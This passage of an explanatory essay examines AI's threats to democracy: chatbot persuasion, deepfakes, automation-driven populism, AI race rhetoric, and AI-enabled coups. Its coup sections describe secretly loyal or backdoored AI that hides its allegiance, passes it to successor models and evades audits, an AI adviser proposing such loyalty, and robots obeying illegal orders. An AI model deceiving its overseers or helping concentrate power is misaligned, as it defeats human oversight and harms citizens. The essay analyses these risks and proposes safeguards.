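Researchers pay people in experiments to engage with a message, but in an election a message can persuade only the voters who encounter it. Suppose a chatbot reaches 5 per cent of voters and wins over 3 per cent of those it reaches. The candidate's share of the vote rises by 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 percentage points. If all these voters would otherwise have backed the opponent, the gap between the two candidates changes by 0.3 points.

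That would have been enough to reverse the 2020 result in Georgia, where Joe Biden won by 0.24 points. But if the conversations took place a month before the election and 40 per cent of the effect lasted, the gap would change by only 0.12 points. If the opponent had an equally good chatbot that reached as many people, the two effects might cancel out.

Few voters seek out such conversations. Only 8 per cent of American adults used a chatbot for information about the 2026 elections, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports from an analysis of chatbot records that most people with political questions want facts, such as the date of the election, and seldom ask whom to vote for. People looking for such facts are unlikely to spend ten minutes arguing with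 a chatbot about immigration. Far more people see the AI summaries above search results, but those summaries don't respond to a reader's objections.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) reported two experiments with 10,417 people in which chatbots were about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate or real campaign advertisements. They estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting voters' attention, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. They also estimated that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand, and concluded that chatbots were not yet a substantial threat.

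Their estimate may be too low. They told the chatbots to build rapport and acknowledge emotions, as good canvassers do, but the British experiments found that a canvassing style worked less well than simply telling the chatbot to be persuasive. They also used models from early 2025 or before. Even with better models, getting people's attention would still be a problem unless people began to discuss politics with an assistant they already used every day.

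### Falsehoods and slanted answers

Persuasive AI could favour demagogues because it doesn't have to be truthful. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but about 30 per cent of claims were wrong in the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions. A model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one without that instruction, so lying didn't help in itself. Models were more persuasive when they made more claims, and a model that has to keep making claims may run out of true ones.

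In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether people felt lied to. An honest campaign has to check its chatbot's claims and discard some, while a demagogue can use them all. The demagogue's advantage is modest, because a careful campaign can still find plenty of true things to say.

AI providers could influence many more people than any campaign, because they write the instructions for chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use. Before Joe Biden withdrew from the 2024 presidential election, Yujin Potter and colleagues asked 935 registered American voters to discuss him and Trump with chatbots that had not been told to persuade them. Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points. Jillian Fisher and colleagues found that the 299 participants in their experiment moved towards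 a chatbot's political bias even when it contradicted their own party. Neither study shows how long the change lasted.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge how 24 models answered 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats thought that most of the models leaned left. A demagogue can point to this perceived slant when he tells supporters to trust only his own sources, even though it doesn't prove that the models' answers are wrong.

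A provider can also change the slant on purpose. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. People noticed because the change was clumsy. It would be much harder to detect a model describing one candidate's scandals a little more gently, and outsiders would have to ask it thousands of matched questions to be sure. Competition helps because journalists can compare different companies' answers, but few users will do so themselves.

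Governments can also put pressure on providers, which could help a demagogue already in office. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". Supporters can cite the Westwood study, in which users from both parties noticed a slant. But the order lets the administration judge what counts as neutral, and a company that wants government contracts may adjust the model it sells to everyone. China goes much further. Its 2023 rules require AI services offered to the public, not just those sold to the government, to uphold "core socialist values".

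Realistic fakes also make it easier to deny real evidence. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that AI had produced a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this tactic in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation kept more support than those who stayed silent, but only when people had read about the scandal rather than seen it on video. Denial may start to work against video too once voters assume that anyone can fake one.

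### What happened in the 2024 and 2026 elections

Before the 2024 elections, the World Economic Forum ranked AI-powered misinformation as the world's greatest short-term threat. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* argues that AI had an underwhelming effect that year and that false content again caused no serious disruption in 2026. The institute is libertarian and generally opposes regulation, but researchers with other views reached similar conclusions about 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive. People could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections in 2024. That figure excludes private conversations with chatbots.

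Campaigns used AI much more in 2026. They and their supporters spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms, over 90 per cent of it on behalf of Republicans, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Many of those Republicans lost. The strategists NHPR interviewed thought the advertisements had not been decisive, partly because so many were absurd, such as one that showed a Michigan candidate and his allies hiding in a Trojan horse. But the losses are poor evidence that the advertisements failed, because Republicans did badly nearly everywhere and might have done worse without them.

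In the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's campaign and its supporters made deepfakes of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico. On 20 October, the day after early voting began, a Russia-linked video falsely accused Talarico of misconduct, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who distrusts an anonymous video might believe the same claim from a search engine. Talarico won anyway. Paxton had earlier beaten Senator John Cornyn in the Republican primary, after an advertisement showed a fake Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. Neither result shows how many votes the fakes changed.

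AI companies stopped some abuse. OpenAI disrupted an Iranian operation to place almost 100 false news stories under the names of seven invented reporters. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center in which chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, sometimes including their own. Bode and Groome summarise another audit, which found that answers about when, where and how to vote were mostly 92 to 95 per cent accurate, with lower accuracy in Spanish. Even a 5 per cent error rate is worrying for questions about registration deadlines.

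The two elections rule out the worst predictions for those years, but not an effect of 0.15 points, as in the example above, because it couldn't be distinguished from the many other causes of a result.

### Automation and support for the radical right

There is better evidence that technology can help radical politicians by making workers feel insecure. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that Trump's 2016 gains over the 2012 Republican candidate were larger in places more exposed to industrial robots. Places that buy robots may differ politically for other reasons, so the researchers predicted American exposure from the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe, which American local politics could hardly have influenced. On their estimates, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure to robots had not grown in the years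 before the election. But the margins in those states were so small that many other factors could also have been decisive.

Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied individual voters in 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015. Someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now work in a shop, so the researchers estimated which job each person would probably have held in the labour market before robots arrived. They then measured each person's exposure to automation by combining this estimate with how easily machines could do that job and how quickly the country adopted robots. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers accounted for attitudes such as nativism.

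Thomas Kurer used surveys that followed the same people over time in Britain, Germany and Switzerland. He found that right-wing populists gained mainly from routine workers who kept their jobs while their occupations declined. Those who became unemployed were more likely to give up on politics. AI has so far had a clearer effect on junior hiring than on total employment, but widespread fear of losing status could be enough to increase support for populists even if few people lose their jobs.

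Americans are worried about AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71 per cent feared that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* found that more adults expected AI to have a bad effect on them and society than a good one, and that majorities thought it was advancing too quickly. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to the NBC exit poll reported by NDTV Profit.

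A demagogue who already blames foreigners can direct workers' anxiety about automation at them. Nicole Wu found that American workers at greater risk from automation were more likely to oppose free trade and want less immigration, even though neither restriction would stop a machine from taking their jobs. Her data come from a single survey in 2016, so they show an association but not that the risk of automation caused these views.

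Other technology has had the opposite effect. Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll followed British workers between 1997 and 2017 and found that computers and software raised the pay of people with middle and high levels of education. Those who benefited became more likely to vote, and to support the Conservatives or the party in government. If AI raises most people's pay, it could calm politics for a while. If it mainly harms young graduates, their anger may not help the radical right, since graduates tend to vote for the left. They could still support a demagogue, though probably not one on the radical right.

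### The race as a political theme

Leaders in many countries have described AI as a contest. Vladimir Putin told students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", though he also promised to share Russia's knowledge. Keir Starmer introduced Britain's AI plan in January 2025 with a call to win the global race, and Ursula von der Leyen told a summit in Paris the next month that the race was far from over. Joe Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead in AI. He also warned that an oligarchy was taking shape and that a "tech-industrial complex" threatened the country. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the Senate, argued in 2023 that America should regulate AI partly because China would otherwise write the rules.

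Critics see the theme of AI rivalry as dangerous even when moderate politicians use it. If losing to a rival would be a catastrophe, judges and legislators who cause delay begin to look disloyal, and a demagogue can accuse them of it. The Progressive reports that Senator Bernie Sanders rejects the Trump administration's description of AI as an arms race with China and wants international talks and a treaty against uncontrollable superintelligence. Defenders of the theme reply that the rivalry is real and that voters are entitled to hear about it. Rivalry can also lead to useful public investment. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which paid for student loans and the teaching of science and languages. The act also required borrowers to swear that they did not support overthrowing the government, until Congress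 removed that requirement in 1962.

Senator Joseph McCarthy is the clearest American example of a demagogue who used the threat from a foreign rival to attack institutions at home. The Soviet Union had spies in the United States, which made his false accusations against officials and soldiers easier to believe and helped him rise. In January 1954 half of Americans viewed him favourably. The Soviet threat remained, but that December the Senate condemned him by 67 votes to 22, and his influence collapsed.

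The AI race has not yet united American voters behind their president, as a sudden attack can. George W. Bush's approval rose from 51 to 90 per cent after 11 September 2001, but a competition over computer models is slow and abstract. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Talk of a race seems to have impressed officials more than the public. Public opinion could change quickly if a Chinese AI system caused a disaster in America, or if a president could plausibly claim that one had.

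### Anger that leads to regulation

Anger at AI can strengthen democratic checks as well as weaken them. In November 2026, opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests over data centres, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The Cato Institute notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to ordinary planning rules. Voters can use zoning votes to delay the buildings that an AI developer needs, though not to regulate its models.

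Polls differ on how much AI mattered in the national vote. Most voters in the NBC exit poll gave it heavy weight, but the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that only 1 per cent named AI as what drove their vote. Both can be right, since a voter may care about AI and still care more about prices. A Democratic adviser quoted by Mills said voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, but weren't angry about any one thing AI had done.

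That feeling is useful to a demagogue, but in 2026 many candidates turned it into demands for regulation. Miller and colleagues report that Democrats campaigned against "AI billionaires", and after the election they promised investigations and subpoenas. Attacking billionaires is not demagoguery in itself, and these candidates wanted Congress to use its powers, not lose them. Some of them may well have exaggerated how many jobs AI had destroyed, and a regulator given its mandate because of false claims could make bad rules. But subpoenas can be challenged in court and bad laws can be repealed. The greater risk may be that Congress investigates for two years and passes nothing, because the next candidate to campaign on this anger could then blame Congress itself.

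## Could a small group use AI to seize power?

A leader without voters' support can still try to take power illegally. In a coup, soldiers or officials overthrow the government. In a self-coup, a leader who took office lawfully seizes powers the constitution denies him, for instance by closing the legislature. Either way, the leader needs many people to help or at least stand aside. If AI did the helpers' work, the leader might need fewer people.

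### How refusal stops a coup

In August 1991 the heads of the Soviet Union's army, police and secret service tried to take over the government. They had tanks in Moscow within hours. But the secret service's best assault unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin, Russia's elected president, was holding out, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol attempted a self-coup on 3 December 2024, when he declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Crowds got in their way, many soldiers moved slowly, and 190 legislators got inside and voted to end martial law. Yoon gave in about six hours after his announcement. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April and credited the citizens who resisted and the soldiers who obeyed half-heartedly. In Peru, by contrast, the army supported President Alberto Fujimori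 when he closed Congress in 1992, and he stayed in power until 2000.

Most soldiers take no active part in a coup. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers mainly want to avoid fighting one another, so they tend to accept whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won, often by taking over a broadcaster. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when they could keep other forces from intervening.

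Even a few participants can endanger a plot to seize power, because any of them may refuse or warn somebody. If 100 officers have to carry out an illegal order, and each independently has a 3 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. A thousand robots with the same software would probably all obey or all refuse, because their decisions would not be independent. AI could therefore remove the check that soldiers provide or make it much stronger, depending on how developers build it.

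### What AI could replace

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are concerned with AI systems far beyond today's, which would surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could operate robots able to replace soldiers completely. In 2025 they noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such systems plausible within five or ten years.

They estimate that by 2030 one AI project might be able to run 1 to 10 billion copies of such a system. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, about five times as long as a human employee, so together the copies would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. They assume the software needs no more computation than a human brain, which nobody has shown. If it needed 1,000 times as much, the copies would still do the work of 5 to 50 million people.

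The simplest danger is AI that openly obeys one person. In one of Forethought's examples, a military facing a rival hurriedly buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots then carry out some illegal orders. A leader may ask for obedient systems without planning a coup, since any president would find them convenient and, as commander-in-chief, would have a legitimate reason to want them.

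An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. The head of an AI company would be in the best position to arrange this, particularly once AI had replaced the researchers who might notice. Secretly loyal systems could help build their successors and pass the loyalty on, and some of these systems could end up in the government or the army. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a model can keep a hidden behaviour through ordinary safety training. But Forethought considers such deception basic and easy to discover so far, and thinks it would currently be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing.

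A few people might have AI much more capable than everyone else's. Even if the military used no autonomous weapons, they could use this AI to plan a conventional coup, find weaknesses in constitutional safeguards or design weapons without human engineers who might expose the plan. If the military did use autonomous weapons, the group could try to hack them. Companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them. When Forethought's report appeared, no American law required companies to disclose what those models could do. California's 2025 law now requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of AI, but the public does not see these summaries.

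These dangers can reinforce one another. A president whose AI adviser was more capable than anyone else's could ask it how to persuade the army to accept AI systems loyal to him. Secretly loyal AI could give good advice to the person it serves and subtly bad advice to everyone else. None of this requires engineers to have solved the problem of controlling AI. A plotter might wrongly believe that his systems were loyal, take power and then lose it to them.

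### One scenario and where it could fail

Forethought combines these dangers in a story about a fictional official, Dr Nathan Reeves. At each step, other people or the AI itself have a chance to stop him.

| What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| In 2030 the US government merges frontier AI development into Project Prometheus and gives Reeves broad authority over it. | Congress refuses the money, divides the authority or leaves rival companies in business. |
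| Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. | The project still needs the researchers, or they alert Congress. |
| He fears that the Pentagon will turn the technology into a weapon. His AI adviser, which only he can use, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. | The adviser refuses to help, or another official can read its conversations. |
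| Each generation of AI passes the loyalty to the next, and security tests fail to find it. | Auditors with comparable AI examine the training records, or the loyalty does not survive later training. |
| The military installs the systems in drones, tanks and communication networks. | The military buys from several suppliers or keeps people in control of its weapons. |
| The president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, and Reeves orders robots to surround the White House. | Enough human troops or independent systems resist. |
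| Reeves declares himself head of state. | Officials, state governments, banks and workers refuse to cooperate. |

If the seven steps were independent, Reeves would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time with an even chance at each (0.5⁷), and 48 per cent of the time with a 90 per cent chance at each. But success at one step can make later steps easier. Once he has replaced his researchers, for example, fewer people can discover the secret loyalty, and a bigger technical lead makes his systems harder to audit, so he is much easier to stop early.

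The story ends when Reeves declares himself ruler, but he would still have to govern. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, workers went on a general strike, and Kapp gave up within five days. Reeves would be safer than Kapp only if AI had already replaced many of the civil servants and workers too.

Reeves starts out wanting to keep a dangerous technology away from people he distrusts, and many founders of AI companies have given similar reasons for building AI. A safeguard that only screens out people with bad intentions would probably let him through.

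### Extreme concentration without a coup

Hadshar also worries that a few people could take control without breaking any law. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she describes a United States that still holds elections, won by the candidate who offers voters the nicest material benefits. People go along with it because they are getting rich. Behind the scenes, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people know and believe.

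Hadshar's article for the same organisation, *Extreme power concentration* (a separate work from the LessWrong essay of that name), argues that once AI systems run much of the economy, government and military, the goals their builders gave them would become the main force shaping the future. If a few people chose those goals, they might not need to give many orders. Power is far more widely spread now. The article notes that more than 2 billion people live in electoral democracies and that no company earns as much as 1 per cent of global GDP.

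It would be hard to tell when a country had reached this condition. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that average citizens had almost no influence on the outcome once the views of the rich and organised interests were accounted for. Critics replied that the rich and the middle class agreed on about nine in ten of those questions, so ordinary people usually got what they wanted anyway. Voters in Hadshar's scenario might also be satisfied with most decisions.

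*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* applies the term only when AI helps some people acquire power, others lose theirs, and that loss becomes structurally entrenched. Donors who win most political arguments would not meet this definition if voters could still defeat them at the next election. But voters might not discover that they had lost this ability until they tried to use it. This kind of takeover may also be harder to resist than a coup, because Hadshar's oligarchs may never have to give an illegal order that someone could refuse.

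### How likely is it?

The most specific estimates come from *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a LessWrong post by nonplus that Forethought's newsletter also published. The post puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem.

| Route to control by fewer than 25 people | Estimate by nonplus |
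|---|---|
| All routes together | about 23% |
| All routes that involve a head of government | more than half of the total |
| An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI | one of the two largest single routes |
| The head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company | one of the two largest single routes |
| All routes that involve only the leaders of AI companies | about 8% |

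The estimated probability of company leaders seizing power alone is fairly low because their own government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. A head of government who works with the company removes that obstacle.

The 23 per cent assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. Someone who gives superintelligence a 60 per cent chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50 per cent chance of being solved if it does, would multiply 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.23 to get about 7 per cent, then add any chance that a tiny group takes control in other circumstances. The figure is also not the probability of a coup in the United States. A general who seized the country but could not dominate others would presumably not control humanity's future, and a ruling committee of 30 would be too large to count as a tiny group.

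The numbers depend heavily on judgement. By nonplus's own description, the ranges are wide and mix gut estimates with a simple model that uses more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into parts can expose inconsistencies, but small errors in the parts multiply. Nobody can reliably tell a 50 per cent chance from a 60 per cent one for events that have never happened. Yet a route with four steps has a 6 per cent chance of success if each step has a 50 per cent chance, and a 13 per cent chance if each has 60 per cent.

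In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar objection to forecasts of human extinction. They support forecasting in general, but argue that these probabilities do not come from a validated model and can make vague fears look like measurements. Their criticism also applies to the percentages here. The ranking of the routes is more credible, because people can examine the argument for it without accepting any number. The argument is that governments have armies and can arrest executives, whereas companies ordinarily cannot arrest government officials.

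### Which steps a race makes likelier

Rushed military adoption has the most direct connection to a race. Forethought expects AI to speed up weapons research so much that an army might fall behind if it waited for careful testing. Commanders could then dismiss the danger of a coup as speculative while seeing a rival as an immediate threat. There are already signs of this attitude. In his January 2026 AI strategy for the Department of War, Pete Hegseth told officials to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment.

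In a race, a company also has to hide its best methods from competitors and spies, and its chief executive can cite the same need for secrecy to limit what employees, auditors and legislators see. Some of this secrecy would be necessary, because stolen models might help a terrorist or a plotter in another country. But security against outsiders doesn't stop an executive who already has access, so Forethought wants safeguards that even senior executives cannot bypass.

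Competition can either prevent or encourage the rise of a single leading project. Today's commercial race keeps several companies near the frontier, which makes it harder for any of them to dominate. But a government that feared losing to China might merge the companies to pool their chips and protect their secrets. The 2024 proposal to Congress for a Manhattan Project-like programme did not call for a merger. Forethought's researchers would avoid one unless it were necessary to reduce other risks.

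Rivalry with another country also brings governments and AI companies closer together. In June 2025 the US Army made part-time officers of four technology executives, including senior figures from Meta and Palantir. They advise the army and command no troops, which is far from a conspiracy. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that officials and AI companies can have serious disagreements, but a president who wanted a company's help to seize power would need only one to agree.

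The two largest routes on nonplus's list support opposite conclusions about whether to race. Democracies have a reason to stay ahead if the main danger is a foreign autocracy. But if it is a president allied with the leading AI company, racing could give that alliance the lead it needs to seize power.

### What stands in a plotter's way

Rival companies are a strong obstacle to a power grab while their models are only months apart, because a group with slightly better AI would face opponents with AI nearly as good. An intelligence explosion could remove this protection. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) also expects every army to need AI to defend itself against other armies' AI, which could leave states dependent on whoever builds it.

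States also have great power over companies. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, which was set to raise more than $34 billion, days after its founder Jack Ma publicly criticised them. An American president would face more legal limits but could still cancel contracts, bring charges or send police to a data centre. These powers are a good reason to doubt that a chief executive could take over alone. They offer no protection against a plot that includes the president, who could use them against any company that refused to help.

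The armed forces could resist as well, and it would take years to automate all of them. A coup might need only a few thousand robots if everyone else stood aside, but human soldiers might be less willing to stand aside for a machine army that might replace them. Plotters would have to persuade them that resistance was hopeless, as in an ordinary coup.

Physical limits matter more for holding a country than for seizing its capital. Military planners have often used a rough rule that pacifying a hostile population takes 20 troops for every 1,000 people, or 6.6 million troops for 330 million Americans. Robots could work longer shifts and surveillance could reduce the number needed, but somebody would still have to manufacture, charge and repair the robots. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could reduce this to less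 than $1, but a group would still need the factories. The troop estimate also assumes widespread resistance, and most dictators rule with far fewer troops because most people obey.

AI might refuse to help seize power. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic compares the model to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. If training makes this refusal reliable, a plotter could not get help from ordinary copies of the model. But the company that trains a model can also train a version without the refusal, and Anthropic says the constitution does not cover some of its specialised models.

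### Safeguards

Audits are the main defence against secret loyalties, and their success depends on access. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, and the one that failed was the only one without access to the model's internals or training data. This is encouraging, but the researchers wanted a fair test, whereas someone plotting to seize power would try to defeat the auditors.

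Under the White House accord, no public authority would receive an auditor's report, as Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. An auditor who suspected a chief executive might therefore have to report to a board that the executive controlled. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, who could at least examine unreleased models, where a secret loyalty would probably begin. *AI #197*, a December issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, reports that OpenAI will also allow such evaluators in some form.

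Hadshar wants several branches of government to have the best AI, according to Qureshi's summary of their interview. Congress and the courts could then check a president's legal arguments or look for signs that someone had compromised a military system. Shared access would also make it harder for one person to benefit from having a better AI adviser than anyone else. But if every branch used the same model and it was secretly loyal to someone, they would all get the same bad advice, so the branches would also need different suppliers.

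The military could buy from several suppliers too. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5 per cent chance of selling secretly loyal systems. With one supplier, there is a 5 per cent chance that the whole automated force is disloyal. With three, the chance that all of it is disloyal falls to about 0.01 per cent, but the chance that at least part of it is disloyal rises to 14 per cent. Since part of an army can be enough for a coup, the loyal systems must be able and willing to stop the others. Forethought therefore also proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Buying from several companies gives no protection if the government orders all of them to make their systems obey the president.

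Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, especially when the agents work for the government. A human soldier may obey an illegal order for fear of prison, but an AI agent has no career or family to protect, and every copy of it could refuse at once.

The difficulty is deciding what the law requires. South Korea's constitution lets martial law restrict the press, the executive and the courts, but not the legislature. In December 2024, a robot that checked only whether the president had signed the order would have helped to close the National Assembly, while one that also checked the order against the constitution would have let the legislators in. In a less obvious case, courts might take weeks to rule, and a leader could use AI to write a plausible justification. Forethought's researchers recognise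 that people may not trust a weapon to make such judgements. One partial solution would be for military AI to refuse any order to use force against legislators, judges or election officials unless independent authorities had approved it.

Law-following AI could also obey a tyrant who changed the law first. In March 1933 the German parliament let Hitler's government make laws without parliamentary approval. The police had arrested many opposition members before the vote, and stormtroopers surrounded the building during it. An AI system that checked only the resulting statute would have treated his later decrees as valid.

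A leader who already has enough power can remove many of these protections. Forethought acknowledges this but argues that early safeguards may prevent an opportunity for a coup from arising, and that a leader may never consider a coup without a clear opportunity. Powerful people also have a reason to support limits while they don't know who will gain the advantage. In the United States, Congress could write the limits into military contracts. The Pentagon, which has already punished one supplier for insisting on limits, would probably object.

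## Would restraint protect freedom better than winning the race?

Safeguards against a takeover at home usually slow AI development, and supporters of the race have a serious reason to resist the delay. If an autocracy built superintelligence first and gained a decisive strategic advantage, it might end freedom everywhere, even in countries that had kept their own leaders in check.

### The case for racing

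Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an influential early version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and he fears that a dictatorship could use it to rule forever. Past dictatorships have ended because they lost a war, their soldiers changed sides or their people revolted. A regime with obedient superintelligence might survive all of these. A democracy that damaged its institutions to win the race might later repair them, but the world might never recover if a dictatorship won.

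Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead would make AI safer. As Rendall and colleagues explain, he wants the United States to get far enough ahead that it can "cash in" part of its lead, slowing down when engineers need more time to make AI systems do what people intend. A country can delay for six months and stay ahead if its lead is a year, but not if it is a month. With a large enough lead, Washington could also negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

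Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made a similar case. In an October 2024 essay, he called for a coalition of democracies to gain "robust military superiority" through AI and hoped for an "eternal 1991". He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that people who warn that China would jump ahead if America slowed down are "absolutely correct". *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, which criticizes his position, quotes his fear of a "global totalitarian dictatorship" and his concern that China already runs a high-tech surveillance state. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have a large lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Anthropic would profit from many of the policies that follow from this argument, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

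Amodei's emphasis changed during 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a whole day to say hello. In September he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that both rivals agreed with him. Democracies could in principle slow down and stay ahead, but only if China slowed down too or was far enough behind.

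### Would a lead be decisive?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) divide the case for racing into four premises: that AGI could be built soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage, and that some rival is racing or probably will. They argue that racing would be extremely dangerous even if all four were true. They also question whether AGI would bring a decisive advantage and whether any rival is racing.

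In their view, being first may not be enough to dominate a rival. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that had only today's AI, but not one whose AI was a single step behind. If AI progress came in numbered steps, a country might need to reach step 30 while its rival was still at step 15. Such a lead would be hard to keep, because the rival could steal the model. Most experts place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, and only level five can withstand a determined operation by a well-resourced state. The rival could also sabotage or bomb the data centres.

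Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, instead grant that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and argue that this makes racing disastrous. A system that could defeat any military could presumably also disable nuclear deterrents, so China and Russia would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The United States could avoid this danger in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing. The project might stay secret, but its enormous data centres would be hard to hide. Or the rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no lead that let it slow down for safety.

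They see the same problem with espionage. If China could steal American research, the lead would disappear, but if it couldn't, it would have more reason to attack.

Critics of racing can't insist both that superintelligence would bring little advantage and that rivals would fight to prevent it, because a lead that is not decisive is hardly worth a war. Katzke and Futerman also assume that governments are well informed and rational, but Rendall and colleagues point out that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and that two nuclear powers would be reluctant to bomb each other over a research project. Supporters of racing still have to answer one of the critics' two objections.

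People could also lose control of the system itself. A lead would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave engineers the least time to learn how to control it. Katzke and Futerman show how a government might accept this danger anyway. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, they will go ahead. Their citizens might reasonably consider extinction worse, since people living under a dictatorship can still hope to outlast it.

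### Would freedom survive a victory?

Katzke and Futerman dispute the usual assumption among supporters of racing that freedom would be safe if a democracy won. They argue that a system strong enough to defeat foreign armies would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. In a race, a rushed and secret project would build that system without public input. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that an American monopoly could create a dictator at home.

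Foreign power doesn't turn into domestic power as readily as this reply implies. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and no president used them to close Congress. Superintelligence is more dangerous to democracy because, unlike a bomb, it might replace the officials and soldiers whose refusal can stop a coup. But that danger also depends on who can give it orders. A country could win the race with systems that required approval from several institutions, if it designed them in time. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a race would leave enough time, and the Pentagon's impatience with Anthropic's limits suggests they are right to worry.

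An American victory that protected freedom in the United States could also reduce it elsewhere. Brazilians and Indians have no vote in American elections, so an American government with a decisive advantage could overrule them whenever it liked. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as not being subject to another's arbitrary power, even if that power is never used, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. By this definition, most people in the world would lose some freedom even if the United States won and behaved well, though they would probably lose much more if a hostile dictatorship won.

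### Is China racing to superintelligence?

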